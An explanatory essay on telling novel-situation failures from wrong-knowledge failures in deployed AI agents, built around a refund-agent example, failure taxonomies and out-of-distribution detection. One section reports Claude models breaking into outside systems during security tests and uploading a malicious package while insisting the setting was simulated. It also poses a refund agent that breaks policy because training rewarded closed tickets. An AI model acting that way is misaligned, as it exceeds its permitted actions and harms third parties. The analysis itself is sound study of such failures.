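# Telling Novel-Situation Failures from Wrong-Knowledge Failures in Deployed Agents

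## What are the two kinds of failure?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or sending a payment, and carries them out through software tools. A deployed agent may misbehave because it met a situation its designers never anticipated, or because it acted on something false it had learned about a situation that was clearly part of its job. These two kinds of failure need different repairs, and they can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

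A *novel-situation failure* is misbehavior in a situation that the designers did not anticipate, build the agent for, or test it in. A *wrong-knowledge failure* is misbehavior within the agent's intended scope that comes from something false the agent has learned. The *intended scope* is the situations that the designers specified and meant the agent to handle.

### A refund agent

For example, an online shop might use an agent that reads return requests, looks up each order, and pays or declines the refund. The shop's policy allows returns for 30 days.

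Some months after the agent goes live, the shop opens a marketplace where outside sellers set their own return rules. One seller gives buyers 60 days. When one of that seller's buyers asks for a refund on day 40, the agent declines because more than 30 days have passed. The agent has the shop's own policy right, but nobody had planned for orders that fall under a different one. We call this the marketplace failure.

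In the same shop without a marketplace, the agent declines a return request on day 20 because it learned a 14-day return window in training. Every part of the request is routine, but the agent has the wrong number of days. We call this the 14-day failure.

Both customers receive the same polite refusal of a valid request. In widely used engineering terms, which Khlaaf (2023) defines in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a failure is a system's inability to perform within its specified limits, and a fault is the flaw in the software that can produce a failure. The two refusals are the same failure caused by different faults. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar separation when it instructs reviewers of agent sessions to write that an agent "modified the wrong file" and leave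 out guesses about what it failed to understand. That is a good habit, but a log that follows it would contain the same entry for both customers.

The two failures need different repairs, because changing 14 to 30 doesn't help marketplace buyers and adding a marketplace rule leaves the 14 unchanged.

### Where the intended scope ends

Makers of automated vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a system is meant to work safely, such as places, weather and times of day. Khlaaf proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general, and argued that general-purpose models have no such defined domain, which makes their risks intractable to evaluate. This also makes failures hard to diagnose, because nobody can settle whether a situation lay outside an agent's intended scope if that scope was never stated.

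The refund agent is an easier case because its job description is fairly short. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts general-purpose agents with domain-specific ones, such as an airline's support agent that can look up and refund tickets but cannot browse the internet. The law may also supply a job description. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, defines a system's "intended purpose" to include the specific context and conditions of use that its provider has set out.

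Even a written scope can be ambiguous. Suppose the shop's documents assign the agent "returns for all orders on our website". Marketplace orders are on the website, so the wording covers them, although the people who wrote it did not have them in mind. The definition above requires both specification and intent, which puts marketplace orders outside the scope, but a lawyer or customer could reasonably read the document the other way. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, find the same ambiguity in engineering usage, where the term sometimes means the conditions engineers ideally expect and sometimes the ones they can actually specify.

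Scope also differs from training data. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is an input unlike those in the model's training data, whether or not it falls within the scope the designers planned. Dario and colleagues worked with a system that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. They checked its 12,212 training images against the range of aircraft positions and angles in the stated scope, and only 7,868 (about 64%) fell inside. They removed the rest. If the model had been trained on those images too, similar inputs would have been out of scope but not OOD.

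Familiarity does not guarantee a right answer either. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for judging safety monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs, because catching unusual inputs is a different task. Dario and colleagues therefore define a separate region for the inputs a model gets right and count errors on familiar inputs as a separate category. The 14-day failure belongs in that category because the answer is wrong even though the request is in scope and the training data are full of requests like it.

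### Novel to whom?

Whether a situation is novel depends on what it is compared with, and researchers have chosen different comparisons. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) defines three levels of novelty. A state of the world is a *world novelty* if it differs by more than a set threshold from every state the agent has encountered. It is an *observation novelty* if the difference is still present in the agent's sensor readings. It is an *agent novelty* if the agent cannot match the input to anything it knows, or flags it as new.

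An order can be novel at one level and not at another. If the order record has no field for the seller, a marketplace order looks to the refund agent like any other order, and Boult and colleagues would call the novelty imperceptible. If the field exists but the agent treats the order as ordinary, they would call the novelty ignored. Their definition of agent novelty excludes any input that the agent confidently misclassifies. So an agent's failure to flag an order as new is weak evidence that the order was familiar.

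None of these levels involves the designers, and neither does a definition from DARPA, the US defense research agency. According to *NovPhy* (2023), DARPA's research program on novelty counts a situation as novel if it violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world. Read literally, this would make the 14-day failure a case of novelty, since a 30-day policy violates the agent's assumption of 14. The definition may suit a program about adapting to surprises, but it erases the distinction between novel situations and wrong knowledge. Tying novelty to one agent's experience also creates a problem, according to *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023). Two agents with different histories can never face the "same" novelty, so nobody can compare them on it.

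For diagnosis it is better to ask about the designers, the training data and the agent separately. In the refund shop the answers combine like this:

| Request | Did the designers foresee it? | Do the training data cover it? | Does the agent's rule give the right answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order, day 20; agent has learned 14 days | Yes | Yes | No | Wrong-knowledge failure |
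| Order paid with a gift card; in the policy, but in no training example | Yes | No | Perhaps | Could go either way |
| Marketplace order, day 40; seller allows 60 days | No | No | No | Novel-situation failure |
| Marketplace order, day 20; seller allows 30 days | No | No | Yes | Correct refund |
| Ordinary order, request written in Welsh | No | Yes | Yes | Correct refund |

The two correct refunds at the bottom are easy to overlook because people rarely investigate successes. Safety engineers do account for such cases. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes a standard for automated driving that sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. One of its four areas is "unknown, not hazardous."

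Boult and colleagues tested an agent that balanced a pole on a moving cart by simulating the effect of each push and choosing the better one. When they changed gravity or the length of the pole, within reasonable limits, the agent did just as well as before, although its simulations still used the old values. It did worse when a steady sideways force that it had not allowed for acted on the cart. An agent can therefore act correctly in a new world even when its model of that world is false. Showing that the situation was new, or that the agent's knowledge was wrong, is not enough by itself to show what caused a failure.

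The two definitions don't cover every way the agent could fail on the gift-card order. If it gets the order wrong because it has no relevant knowledge, neither label fits, since the designers foresaw the situation and the agent has learned nothing false. Dario and colleagues classify such inputs as inside the scope but outside the training distribution, and they attribute the risk to shortcomings in development, such as patchy training data.

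### Changed inputs and changed answers

Statisticians distinguish between two kinds of change over time. *Covariate shift* is a change in how often each kind of input x occurs, P(x), while the right answer y for each input, P(y|x), stays the same. *Concept shift* is a change in P(y|x).

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates covariate shift with a car detector trained only on sunny days. Images taken in rain look different, but what counts as a car stays the same. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. If the hospital begins to see somewhat more young adults, this covariate shift does little harm because the training data contain plenty of them. An influx of patients much older than any in the data is also a covariate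 shift, but a dangerous one. A new microbe that causes especially severe illness in children produces a concept shift, because the same age now carries a different risk.

In the refund shop, a January rush of unwanted presents is covariate shift. If the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 21, that is concept shift, and an agent that still applies 30 would commit a wrong-knowledge failure because its rule is out of date. The 14-day failure involves no shift, because the window had always been 30 days.

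Marketplace orders are harder to classify. The usual measure of concept shift averages |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, the gap between the right answer before the change, f_S(x), and the right answer after it, f_T(x), over the inputs that now occur. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this measure breaks down when some of those inputs could not have occurred before. The old data do not constrain f_S(x) for such inputs, so it can take any value, and so can the average. The shop had no policy on marketplace orders before they existed, so it may not make sense to ask whether the right answer for them has changed.

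Chen and Xia address this by pairing new inputs with old ones so that the total distance between partners is small, then comparing the right answers within each pair. A marketplace order on day 40 would probably pair with an ordinary order on day 40. The old answer was to decline and the new one is to pay, so the measure registers a shift. The result is well defined, but it depends on what counts as a small distance between two orders.

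All of that assumes the agent can see that an order came from the marketplace. If the record omits the seller, two identical inputs now have different right answers, and the same event shows up as concept shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses the term "hidden context" for information that determines the answer but is missing from the inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) finds that concept shifts are prevalent in tabular data for this sort of reason, and order records are tabular data. Whether the marketplace produces unfamiliar inputs or changed answers can thus depend on one database column. Barboza and colleagues warn more generally that changes with different causes can look alike in the data but require different adaptations.

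### One incident, several causes

The two kinds of failure can also occur together. Suppose the refund agent has always had the 14-day rule, but the rule has never mattered because the shop's customers nearly always return things within ten days. Then the marketplace opens. Its goods come from overseas and take two weeks to arrive, and buyers begin asking for refunds around day 20. The sellers use the shop's own 30-day policy, but the agent declines every one of these requests. The refusals require both a situation that nobody anticipated and knowledge that was false all along.

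Road-vehicle engineers treat this as the normal structure of an accident. The international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022) describes a hazard as the product of a functional insufficiency, meaning a weakness in a system's specification or performance, and a "triggering condition" in the scenario that sets it off. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) gives the example of a car whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The weakness does no harm until there is a slower vehicle ahead on a curved road. An investigator who had to record either the radar or the road as the cause would leave out part of the explanation.

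The two-way division might also miss the cause of a failure. A *disposition failure* is misbehavior that comes from a learned tendency, such as recklessness, rather than from missing or false knowledge. For example, a refund agent might have the 30-day rule right, read that an order is 45 days old, and issue the refund anyway because its training rewarded closed tickets. A better policy document would not help, because the agent already has the rule right.

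Such a tendency can easily look like a mistaken belief. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. This appears to be a case of false knowledge supplied by the prompt. But when investigators re-ran the model from points in the record, with edits that made the simulation story less plausible, its behavior did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown recklessness and biased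 reasoning.

The setting was also new, since Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds. An investigator who could choose only between the two original labels could have made a decent case for either and still missed the tendency that Anthropic considers the main problem.

### Three moments of attribution

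*Failure attribution* means naming the cause of a failure, or the step at which it began. People and monitoring software attempt it at three moments, with very different evidence available at each.

Before the agent acts, there is a request and perhaps a written scope, but no outcome, so a check can only predict trouble. It might flag an unfamiliar seller on a marketplace order, if the record names one, but it would not flag an ordinary return on day 20.

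Evidence accumulates during the run, such as when a tool returns an error or the customer quotes the policy back at the agent. There is still time for a *fallback*, a safe default such as stopping or handing over to a person. However, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that agents often give no sign of having failed, whereas an ordinary program would halt with an error message, and that a bad early decision may have visible consequences only many steps later.

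People who investigate a failure later have the whole *trace*, the record of the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and tool results. They also know the outcome and can run experiments. Just as important, they may be able to ask the designers whether they anticipated marketplace orders, which the trace does not record. An outsider, or the agent itself, can compare a situation with the written scope and infer whether the designers anticipated it, but confirming a novel-situation failure requires access to the designers or their documents.

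Further investigation can change a diagnosis. In its first report, on July 30, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, mainly because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It revised that view after closer reading, re-runs and analysis of the models' internal activity, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements. Anthropic also searched its training process for the origin of the biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause.

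## How do failure classifications separate them?

A failure classification gives investigators a fixed list of labels. It can separate novel situations from wrong knowledge only if some labels refer to causes, but many classifications of AI failures list mostly symptoms.

### Absent, wrong or not retrieved

The classification closest to this distinction appears in *Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999), which describes Meta-AQUA, a program that read short computer-generated stories and tried to explain why things happened in them. When an explanation was wrong, the program searched a trace of its own reasoning for the cause and chose a way to correct its knowledge.

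Cox and Ram listed symptoms and causes separately. A symptom is something the program can detect, such as a contradiction between its explanation and the story's, or an impasse in which it finds no explanation. The causes lie in the program's knowledge, goals, reasoning methods or input. In each of these four areas, the item the program needs can be missing or wrong, and so can the step that selects it, which makes 16 causes. Meta-AQUA dealt with only the four that concern knowledge. *Introspective Multistrategy Learning* (Cox, 1996), the doctoral thesis behind the program, defines these four roughly as follows. The repairs in the last column come from the program's worked examples.

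| Cause | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Novel situation | The program has no knowledge that would let it interpret the input | Acquire a new explanation and generalize it |
| Incorrect domain knowledge | False knowledge leads it to misread the input or draw a bad inference | Revise the false belief to fit the new example |
| Missing association | The right knowledge is in memory, but the program can't retrieve it | Reorganize memory so that the right cues lead to it |
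| Erroneous association | It retrieves knowledge that doesn't apply here | Work out when each explanation applies and file them separately |

Cox's definition of "novel situation" differs from the one in the previous section because it depends only on what the program knows. The gift-card order, which the shop's policy covered but the training data did not, would count as a novel situation for an agent that knew nothing relevant, even though the designers had foreseen it.

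In one story, a police dog barks at a vase. Meta-AQUA's background knowledge said that dogs bark only at living things that threaten them, so its first explanation was that the vase had threatened the dog. The story later revealed that the dog had detected marijuana inside. Meta-AQUA diagnosed three causes of its error. It had never encountered the idea that dogs bark when they detect drugs (novel situation), its knowledge of what dogs bark at was wrong (incorrect domain knowledge), and it had applied the threat explanation where it didn't fit (erroneous association).

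Meta-AQUA then widened its definition of barking to cover barking at any physical object, generalized the new explanation from this particular vase to containers of contraband, and filed the two explanations under different cues. It had to widen the definition before filing the explanations because the filing step relied on that definition.

In a later story the dog barks at a rug with marijuana underneath. Meta-AQUA had filed its drug explanation under "dog barks at container", and a rug is not a container, so it did not retrieve the explanation. It first classified this as a novel situation and tried to learn the explanation that the story later provided. It found a nearly identical explanation already in memory only when it tried to store the new one, so the real cause was a missing association. Cox and Ram conclude that the program cannot determine in advance whether knowledge is missing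 or merely unretrieved, and that a fixed set of if-then rules would not be enough to assign blame.

A deployed agent can have the same problem. Suppose a refund agent can search a database containing the shop's return policy, but turns down a gift-card refund without checking it. An investigator who sees only the refusal might conclude that the agent needs new information, even though it could have looked up the policy.

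Cox and Ram tested Meta-AQUA on 166 stories, split into six runs. Meta-AQUA read each run three times, once with planned repairs, once with the same kinds of repair in random order, and once with no learning. For each odd or interesting event, it could earn one point for asking a question, another for giving any answer, and a third for an answer that the researcher judged correct. It averaged about 94 points per run with planned repairs, 76 with random order and 47 without learning. On one story, it scored lower with randomly ordered repairs (6) than with no learning (7).

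This is good evidence that the order of repairs matters. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of the diagnoses, because Meta-AQUA used the same diagnostic step in both learning conditions. The story generator also supplied the correct explanations, which a deployed agent seldom gets.

Cox describes MINERVA, a learning program whose creators avoided diagnosing failures by assuming that its existing knowledge was consistent, its input free of noise and its memory search exhaustive. Under those assumptions, only missing knowledge can cause a failure. A developer who responds to every agent failure by adding another paragraph to the instructions is in effect assuming that too.

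The line between absent and wrong knowledge also depends on how we describe the knowledge. Cox counts a rule that lacks a condition as incomplete, and a rule with an extra condition as incorrect. In the marketplace failure, the agent's rule is "decline if more than 30 days have passed". It lacks the condition "and the shop itself is the seller", so it is incomplete by Cox's definition. But we could also write the agent's belief as "every order has a 30-day window", which looks simply false.

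The designers' intended scope offers a way to choose between the two descriptions of the marketplace failure, either of which would otherwise be defensible. Every order the designers had in mind had a 30-day window, so the 30-day belief was true throughout the intended scope and became false only when the marketplace opened. The 14-day belief was false within that scope from the start.

### Sorting failures by what needs repair

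*A Functional Taxonomy of Abstract Plan Failures* (Owens, 1991) sorts failures by the knowledge an agent would have to change to avoid repeating them. Its main example is a robot vehicle that runs low on fuel because it cannot find a fuel cache where it expected one.

Owens separates recovery from repair. Recovery means getting fuel, perhaps by finding another source or calling for help. To repair its knowledge, the robot has to work out which of its decisions led to the shortage. The shortage looks like a resource management problem, and may be one if the robot misjudged how much fuel the trip would take. But the robot may also have had no goal of preserving fuel, or ranked finishing quickly above it, or been wrong to rely on a cache at all in an area where other vehicles could take the fuel. Owens groups such causes into failures of goals, tasks, resources and timing.

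The refund shop recovers from both failures the same way, by apologizing and paying the customer, so a successful recovery doesn't show what caused the failure. A shop that handles complaints well could keep paying customers for the same undiagnosed fault for months.

Owens puts both refusals in one category, task selection, because each time the agent chose the wrong action. Only the reason for the choice distinguishes them. Owens lists several possible reasons, and one is that the agent knew of no action for its goal and borrowed one that had worked for a similar goal. This fairly describes the marketplace failure, in which the agent treated another seller's order like one of the shop's own. The reason was different in the 14-day failure, where the agent had a rule for exactly this kind of order but the rule was wrong.

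To find such reasons, Owens recommends that agents record their difficult decisions, including the options they nearly chose, so that close calls can be checked first after a failure. This works only for things the agent considered. If the robot has no goal of preserving fuel, it will never reason about threats to its fuel supply, and its records won't mention them. Owens compares it to a person who doesn't know that cars need gasoline and cannot explain why the car has stopped. Such a person usually has to learn the reason from someone else. The refund agent has a similar problem if it doesn't know that sellers can set their own policies.

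Owens also warns against repairs that are too broad. A vehicle that slides off a snowy road should learn which conditions call for a lower speed, rather than drive slowly everywhere. Similarly, a shop that responded to the marketplace failure by changing 30 days to 60 would start accepting late returns of its own goods.

### Bad rules and misapplied good rules

Psychologists and engineers drew a related distinction while studying human error. In 1983, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who worked on industrial plant safety, described three levels of human performance. At the skill-based level, people carry out practiced routines with little conscious attention. At the rule-based level, they recognize a situation and apply a rule they already have. At the knowledge-based level, they have no suitable rule and must reason from their understanding of how things work.

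The British psychologist James Reason used these levels to classify errors in *Human Error* (1990). Skill-based errors are slips and lapses, in which a person has the right plan but carries it out badly. Rule-based mistakes happen when someone misapplies a good rule or applies a bad one. Knowledge-based mistakes happen when someone reasons badly about a problem that no rule fits.

Reason's terms are easy to confuse with the ones used here. The 14-day failure is a wrong-knowledge failure, but Reason would call it a rule-based mistake, not a knowledge-based one, because the agent applied a bad rule.

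Reason would call the marketplace failure a rule-based mistake, the misapplication of a good rule, even though nobody had given the agent a rule for marketplace orders. The order looked ordinary and the 30-day rule appeared to fit, so the agent used it. Reason thought this kind of mistake especially likely the first time a person meets an exception to a rule that has always worked. People reach the knowledge-based level, where they reason without a rule, only after noticing that their rules don't fit, so a new situation often leads to a rule-based mistake.

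Reason's account is about people and may not apply neatly to language models. A model might not store a separate rule about refunds. "Bad rule" is a reasonable summary of how the agent behaves across many orders, but it has not been shown to describe the model's internal workings.

### What the designers left out

The schemes of Cox and Ram, Owens, and Reason describe the person or program that made the error, and none has a label for a gap in the designers' plans. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality, has such a label. It divides functional insufficiencies into two types. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or flaw in what the designers wrote down, such as no mention of a police officer directing traffic by hand. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what the system can technically do, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian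 in low sun.

Under this division, the marketplace failure comes from insufficient specification, because the shop's documents did not cover sellers' own policies. The 14-day failure fits better under performance, because the specification was 30 days and the agent did not meet it.

ISO 21448 is an imperfect fit because it covers hazards in systems that are working as built. It leaves malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, including those caused by software bugs, to a companion standard, ISO 26262. If a programmer had typed 14 instead of 30, that bug would fall under ISO 26262. But when a model learns the number 14 in training, there is no faulty line of code, and engineers could reasonably disagree about which standard applies.

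Insufficient specification need not involve a novel situation either. If a typo in the shop's policy document gave the window as 14 days, the specification would be at fault even for a routine order.

The standard addresses novelty by separately classifying scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Engineers try to discover unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis and testing, then reduce their risk. Once discovered, a scenario becomes known, so its classification changes over time. When the agent first refuses a marketplace refund, the scenario is unknown and hazardous. If a customer complains and the shop investigates, the scenario becomes known, even though the agent may refuse the next customer in the same way. An incident log should record what the designers knew on the day of the failure, because the marketplace will be familiar to anyone who reads the log a year later.

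### Classifications built from agents' failures

More recent schemes start from traces, which are records of what language-model agents did. The best known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Expert annotators studied about 150 traces from systems in which several agents work together, and grouped the failures into 14 modes, such as repeating a step, failing to ask for clarification, and checking a result incorrectly. Cemri and colleagues then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces.

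The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. If two people each label 90% of failures "wrong knowledge" at random, they will agree on 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), but their kappa will be 0.

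The high score shows that people can apply MAST's labels consistently, which may be partly because most of the labels describe visible behavior. Two annotators reading a trace might agree that an agent failed to ask for clarification but disagree about why. The failure gets the same MAST label whether the agent didn't know that marketplace orders were different, falsely believed that every seller used the shop's policy, or had learned in training to avoid asking questions.

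In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) criticize MAST for not connecting failures to the components of a system. They collected 13,602 bug reports and code fixes from 40 open-source agent projects and examined a sample of 385. Like Cox and Ram, they made separate lists, with 34 types of fault, 12 symptoms and 12 root causes.

Their kappa scores measure how well two annotators agreed on which projects to include. Agreement was only 0.32 at first and rose to 0.83 after they refined their criteria. Two of the researchers then labeled the sampled faults in batches of 25 and resolved disagreements by discussion. This produced agreed labels, but it doesn't show how often two people working separately would choose the same cause.

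The most common root causes were mismatches in data format between components (28.0% of the causes they labeled) and changes in outside software that the agent depended on (21.9%). A programmer can act on these, but none of the 12 root causes is a false belief in the model or a situation that the designers failed to foresee. This is largely because Shah and colleagues studied bug reports and merged fixes, which record problems that programmers solved by editing a project's files. Their sample also leaned toward frameworks for building agents, which supplied 234 of the 385 faults, compared with 37 from finished applications.

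Shah and colleagues also calculated the probability of each cause given a symptom, which they call the confidence of a rule. Of the 28 failures to install required software, 26 came from changes in outside software. But the symptom nearest to a wrong refund decision is "agent behaviour anomalies", which covers actions that depart from the planned workflow, and it appeared only 24 times. Half of those cases came from "state management complexity", meaning trouble keeping track of information between steps. This cause's overall share is only 14.1%, so the symptom is a useful clue, but an investigator who always inferred this cause from it would be wrong half the time.

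Some of the associations are also less informative than they look, because the labels nearly repeat each other. For example, failures in handling exceptions (a program's error signals) tend to have "unhandled exceptions" as their symptom, and these tend to have "error propagation failures" as their root cause.

Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, and 122 said the classification broadly matched their experience. One respondent objected that many failures involve output that "looks correct but is logically wrong". Both refund refusals are of this type. In each case, the agent reads the request, looks up the order and sends a well-formed reply, and no error message appears.

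### The refund failures under each scheme

The table below applies the six schemes to four failures from the refund shop. The first two are the marketplace and 14-day failures. The third is a mistake on the gift-card order by an agent with no relevant knowledge, and the fourth is the refund on day 45 by an agent that knew the 30-day rule but had learned to close tickets no matter what. The schemes were not designed for refund agents, so some entries are open to argument.

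| Scheme | Marketplace failure | 14-day failure | Gift-card mistake | Day-45 refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and Ram | Novel situation, with erroneous association | Incorrect domain knowledge | Novel situation | Wrong goal |
| Owens | Task selection | Task selection | Task selection | Goal priorities |
| Reason | Good rule misapplied | Bad rule applied | Knowledge-based mistake | Violation |
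| ISO 21448 | Insufficiency of specification | Performance insufficiency | Performance insufficiency | Performance insufficiency |
| MAST | Failure to ask for clarification | Disobeying the task specification, if the instructions give 30 days | Failure to ask for clarification | Disobeying the task specification |
| Shah and colleagues | Data mismatch, if the software drops the seller's name | No matching cause | No matching cause | No matching cause |

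The day-45 refund is a disposition failure, and the older schemes handle it fairly well. Owens has a category for agents that rank their goals badly. Reason separates errors from violations, in which people knowingly depart from a rule. But under MAST, the day-45 refund can get the same label as the 14-day failure, even though only the agent in the 14-day failure had the rule wrong.

The most important disagreement is over the gift-card mistake. Cox and Ram's scheme groups it with the marketplace failure because the agent lacked knowledge in both cases, while ISO 21448 groups it with the 14-day failure because in both cases the designers had specified the right behavior and the agent fell short of it. Both groupings are accurate, but either could mislead someone who treated it as the whole diagnosis. A manager who saw the mistake in a cluster of "novel situations" might blame the planners,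 although they had done their job and the gap was in the training data. An engineer who saw it labeled a "performance insufficiency" might look for a false belief to correct, although the agent had no belief on the matter.

An investigator could avoid this by recording two things about each failure: whether the designers had foreseen the situation, and whether the agent's relevant knowledge was absent, false, or correct but unused. The marketplace failure would then be unforeseen, the 14-day failure foreseen with false knowledge, and the gift-card mistake foreseen with absent knowledge. The investigator can usually get the first entry from the designers or their documents. The second is harder to determine for a language model than it was for Meta-AQUA, which kept its explanations as separate items in memory and could check a new one against them. A language model has no such list, so an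 investigator has to infer from its behavior, or from measurements of its internal activity, whether it had a false rule or no rule.

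## Does detecting an unfamiliar input identify the cause of an error?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how far each input differs from the training data and flags inputs whose scores cross a threshold. Classifying flagged errors as novel-situation failures and unflagged errors as wrong-knowledge failures is often wrong, partly because of what the scores measure and partly because an input's unfamiliarity may have nothing to do with the error.

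### How a detector scores an input

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Suppose the refund agent used a classifier with three labels: pay, decline, and ask a person. The classifier turns a request into a list of numbers, called features, that summarize the patterns it has learned to detect. It uses the features to compute one raw number, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

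Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, take two popular scores as their main examples. The maximum softmax probability is the model's confidence in its preferred label:

s(x) = max_c p(y = c | x)

Here x is the input and c runs over the labels. If the logits are 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is about 0.94. If they are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the largest probability is 0.40, and a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the input.

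The Mahalanobis score uses the features. Engineers run the training data through the model and record the average features μ_c for each label, along with a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. They then score a new input with features e(x) by its distance from the nearest average:

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ⁻¹ scales the distance by the usual spread. If the only feature were an order's price, with an average of $40 and a standard deviation of $10 for every label, a $45 order would score −0.25 and a $90 order −25. Because of the minus sign, a lower score means a less familiar input, as with the first score.

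Engineers often set a detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. Another common measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

In the 14-day failure, both scores would probably look normal, because the request is routine and the agent may be very confident that it should decline.

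### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's uncertainty can have two sources. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise in the world and remains however much data the model gets. If half of the customers who write "it doesn't work" have a faulty product and half have forgotten to charge it, no amount of training will let the agent distinguish the two groups from those words alone.

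Engineers can estimate the two by training several models on the same task and comparing their answers. Li and colleagues give the standard formula:

H(E[p(y | x, Θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, Θ))] + I(Y; Θ)

Θ is the choice of model, E is an average over models, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each model (aleatoric), and the second reflects disagreement between models (epistemic). If two models both give even odds of "pay" and "decline", all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If instead one gives "pay" a probability of 1 and the other gives "decline" a probability of 1, the average prediction is still even odds, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

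High epistemic uncertainty looks like a sign of missing knowledge, but a low value is no evidence that the knowledge is right. Models that all learned a 14-day window from the same data will agree with one another even if that window is wrong.

Li and colleagues also doubt that epistemic uncertainty can reveal new inputs. With unlimited familiar data, the models would stop disagreeing, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that also estimated its own epistemic uncertainty. As they added training data, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a model without the estimate.

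In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be distinguished in practice. If they can, a measure of aleatoric uncertainty should predict errors better on familiar images, and a measure of epistemic uncertainty should predict them better on new kinds of image. The aleatoric measure was generally better on familiar images, but the epistemic measure had no matching advantage on new kinds. They concluded that their experiments could not distinguish the two types of uncertainty.

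### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a perfect detector of errors. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. Despite its name, this scope is not the one the designers intended. A model may generalize correctly to an unfamiliar input, and flagging that input interrupts the model for no benefit. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also work as intended and still miss an error, because the model may get a familiar input wrong.

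Unfamiliarity is also a matter of degree. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No single step obviously turned the photographs into a different kind of input.

To measure the gap, they simulated a perfect detector, using their knowledge of which images came from outside the training distribution. They ran it in 54 scenarios, combining 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of neural network. In the 18 scenarios where the unfamiliar images belonged to categories the model had no label for, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were distorted versions of familiar ones.

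The missing-label scenarios are the most favorable for a detector, because the model cannot be right about an image whose label it doesn't have. An agent in a novel situation can often still be right. For a marketplace order, the correct action is still "pay" or "decline", and the refund agent will get some of these orders right.

### What the scores measure

Real detectors are also far from perfect. Li and colleagues argue that better scoring rules will not fix this, because the scores do not measure whether an input is new. Feature distance measures whether the model represents an input unusually, and confidence measures whether the model is unsure which of its labels to choose.

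Training a model to tell cats from trucks doesn't require it to learn what separates cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The refund agent could have the same problem with marketplace orders if its training never required it to use the seller's name.

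For larger models, the benchmark was a simple classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector could not be trained this way. Even this classifier made mistakes on the harder sets of images, so the features lacked some of the information needed to tell the two apart. When the information was present, ordinary distance scores often obscured it by including irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images worked badly on others.

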